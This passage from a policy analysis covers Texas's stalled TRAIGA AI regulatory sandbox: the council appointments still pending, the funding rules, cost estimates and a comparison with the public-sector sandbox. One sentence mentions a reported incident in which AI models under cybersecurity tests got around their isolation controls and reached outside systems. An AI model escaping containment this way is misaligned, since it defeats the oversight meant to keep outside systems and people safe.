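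DIR could also open the program without waiting for the council, and might argue that the legislature did not mean to let three officials block the sandbox by leaving seats empty. That would be risky for participants, because a competitor or a local prosecutor could argue that DIR had set up the program unlawfully and that its waivers were void. A company that had been working without a license would have the most to lose. A cautious company would therefore want DIR to consult the council first.

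DIR's recent rules on government AI give a rough idea of how long the sandbox application form might take. DIR proposed the first of those rules in November 2025, and its board adopted them in February 2026. At that pace, a sandbox rule proposed in January 2027 would be ready around April. DIR and the agencies would still have to review the first applications after that.

### When the Act requires DIR to act

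DIR may not have to create the sandbox yet, because the funding condition excuses an agency from any duty that the legislature has not specifically funded for the fiscal year. The current two-year state budget ends on 31 August 2027.

Under Section 9 of the Texas Legislature's enrolled text, an agency that relies on this excuse must certify to the Legislative Budget Board, the legislature's budget agency, that it did not carry out the duty. The agency must include the certification in its next budget request, along with an estimate of what the duty would cost in each year of the next two-year budget.

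The budget request is called a Legislative Appropriations Request. The Legislative Budget Board's *Legislative Appropriations Request Instructions* (2026), issued in July, cover requests for fiscal years 2028 and 2029 (September 2027 to August 2029).

DIR therefore cannot use the funding condition to drop the sandbox without disclosing it. If it did not implement the sandbox in fiscal year 2026 because it had no appropriation, its latest request should state that and include the cost. GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*, an article about that request, mentions no such statement, though a news summary could easily have left it out.

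The word "specifically" could cause disagreement. If the legislature gave DIR a lump sum for AI without mentioning the sandbox, DIR could argue that creating it was still optional. Lawmakers could prevent this by naming the sandbox in the budget they write in 2027.

The funding condition has little to do with the missing appointments. It excuses state agencies from duties, but the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker choose the council's members, and choosing them costs almost nothing. If the council counts as a state agency, however, the condition could let it delay its required training for government staff until the legislature funds the training.

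### What the program was supposed to cost

The Legislative Budget Board's final fiscal note on the Act puts DIR's direct costs at about $8.1 million over two years, roughly a third of the $24.9 million total. The DIR figure excludes benefits and equipment for new staff, which the note doesn't split between DIR and the attorney general's office.

DIR said it would need eight more people, at about $1.1 million a year in salaries:

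- two systems analysts with expertise in AI
- two programmers to coordinate the testing of systems in the sandbox
- a compliance analyst for AI policy, risk and privacy
- a contract specialist
- a program coordinator
- a technical writer for the annual report and the program's procedures

It also expected technology costs of $3 million a year, with $2 million for cloud hosting and computing and $1 million for security and compliance audits and for supporting vendors and agencies. DIR thought each system in the sandbox could cost between $50,000 and $400,000, so the $1 million might cover between two and 20 systems a year.

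These estimates suggest that DIR had a technical sandbox in mind, where it would host companies' systems and help test them. Chapter 553 doesn't require that. A company could run its system on its own servers while DIR judged applications, dealt with the licensing agencies and read the quarterly reports. A program like that should cost much less, but it would need people who understand licensing law, and none of DIR's eight posts is for a lawyer.

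The note also lists no costs for the licensing agencies. The Legislative Budget Board consulted the Texas Medical Board and the Department of Licensing and Regulation, either of which might have to decide whether to let a company into the sandbox. Reviewing an unfamiliar AI system would take their staff some time, and an agency short of time may find it easier to refuse the company.

The note assumes that existing resources could cover any administrative costs of the council, so it includes no salary for the executive director the council is allowed to hire.

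### Has anyone paid for it?

According to the fiscal note, which only estimates costs, the Act itself appropriates no money. It is unclear whether the legislature funded the sandbox or the council in the 2026–27 budget. DIR probably did not request money for them in its own budget request for those years, because agencies normally prepare their requests the summer before a session, and Capriglione did not file the first version of the bill until December 2024.

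GovTech reported that DIR is requesting about $7.1 million for AI for 2028–29, or about $3.6 million a year. The responsibilities DIR lists under AI are governance and training in the public sector, help for agencies that want to use AI tools, "AI sandbox programs", and staff support for the AI advisory bodies. The plural "programs" suggests that DIR expects to run both sandboxes. DIR also wants permission to carry unspent AI money from the first year into the second, which would help if the TRAIGA sandbox started late.

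DIR requested no "exceptional items", the Texas term for requests on top of an agency's baseline. The AI money is in the baseline, which the state told agencies to cut by 3%, so DIR probably already has some AI funding in its current budget. That doesn't show that any of it is for the TRAIGA sandbox.

The request looks small compared with what the legislature's budget staff expected DIR's new AI duties to cost. The Legislative Budget Board estimated about $7.3 million over two years for Senate Bill 1964, the law behind the public-sector sandbox. The Legislative Budget Board (2025) estimated about $8.1 million for House Bill 2818, which created an AI division inside DIR. Both figures are for committee versions of the bills. These estimates and DIR's direct costs under TRAIGA add up to about $23.6 million, more than three times the request. The estimates may overlap, because the same staff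 could do some of the work under all three laws. Even so, if the legislature grants only what DIR has requested, DIR will probably have to run a much smaller program than the one in the fiscal note.

This doesn't show that a lack of money has delayed the sandbox. GovTech's account of the August meeting doesn't include a reason from Sauerhoff for the pending appointments or discuss the timing of the company sandbox. DIR has also been going through a major reorganization. It has been handing its statewide cybersecurity work to a new agency, Texas Cyber Command, and transferred 46 posts there on 1 March 2026.

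### The sandbox that has opened

DIR has made more progress with the public-sector sandbox. The statute, as printed in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2026), directs DIR to help public bodies contract with vendors to develop and test AI systems before deployment. The tests can go ahead "without requiring full compliance with otherwise applicable regulations".

DIR first tried the program internally. By August 2026 it had begun work with six state agencies, all in the early stages, and several others had expressed interest, GovTech reported. The article does not name the agencies or describe what they are testing.

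| | TRAIGA sandbox | Public-sector sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Law | House Bill 149 | Senate Bill 1964 |
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Who takes part | Companies, with limited access to the market | Public bodies and the vendors they contract with |
| New DIR posts in the fiscal note | Eight, for all of DIR's work under the Act | Three |
| Estimated technology costs over two years | $6 million | $4 million |
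| Related advisory body | The council, with appointments pending in August 2026 | A board whose eight members Abbott named in November 2025 |
| Progress by August 2026 | No public sign of opening | Early work with six agencies |

The four-month head start explains only part of the difference. The public-sector sandbox is also much closer to DIR's normal work with state agencies and their vendors, whereas the TRAIGA sandbox involves other regulators' rules for private companies.

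A company could take part in the public-sector sandbox as a vendor, but that would be a poor substitute. It would first need a public body that wanted its product. It would then be testing the product for that body and would gain no new right to sell it to the public.

DIR's board members asked Sauerhoff about the security of the sandbox environments. They had recently heard about an incident in which AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around their isolation controls and reached outside systems. Sauerhoff said that DIR separates the environments from one another, controls access and traffic, and can delete an environment and its data after a test. Such isolation would be of limited use in the TRAIGA sandbox, where the system deals with real customers during a live test. The public's protection would depend more on the mitigation plan and on how closely DIR and the licensing agencies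 watched the test.

### Rules for the government's own AI

DIR has also written rules for AI in government, in Chapter 219 of the Texas Administrative Code. GovTech's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use* describes the first part, a proposed code that DIR published for comment on 7 November 2025. It covered state agencies and local governments and had seven principles: human oversight, fairness, accuracy, redress, transparency, privacy and security. Public bodies would have to be able to switch off a system that malfunctioned or caused harm. They would also need a process for challenging harmful AI-driven decisions, and could not present a system as human.

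DIR's board adopted the rules in February 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The rules combine the code of ethics with minimum standards for agencies that buy, build or use AI, including systems subject to "heightened scrutiny". The proposed rules used that term for systems that affect legal rights, critical services or sensitive decisions. DIR expected state agencies to adopt their own AI ethics policies by August.

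These rules don't bind private companies, so they would not fill the gaps in the sandbox chapter. They could still be a useful model. For example, DIR could ask sandbox applicants for the same off switch and appeals process it proposed for government bodies.

DIR has carried out some of its other AI duties, a few of which come partly from TRAIGA. It published a standard notice called AI System Facts, which public bodies can use to tell people about an AI system. Sauerhoff said the notice satisfies both House Bill 149 and Senate Bill 1964. DIR also added questions about AI to its 2026 review of state agencies' technology, and every agency completed the review. By early May, DIR had approved 57 AI training programs for government employees and turned down 21, and by August it had approved more than 100.

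DIR has also offered its own free course since April. All this training covers much of the council's one substantive duty, so the council's absence matters less. Nobody seems to be doing the council's other work, such as studying how Texas regulates AI.

### Could federal law get in the way?

Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation when Abbott signed the Act. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had reworked the proposal so that states trying to regulate AI would lose money from a federal broadband program, according to GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*. Texas's allocation from the program was $3.3 billion.

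That attempt ended when the Senate removed the moratorium. But Abbott's instruction to protect federal funding, given in his signing message, covers any federal law that blocks states from enforcing AI rules, so it would presumably apply if Congress passed such a law later.

The sandbox would probably be safer from such a law than the Act's bans would be, because it relaxes state rules and the council cannot make any. If Congress blocked only rules written specifically for AI, ordinary licensing laws would remain in force, so companies would still have a reason to want the sandbox. If Congress also stopped Texas from applying its licensing laws to AI products, the sandbox would have almost nothing left to waive.
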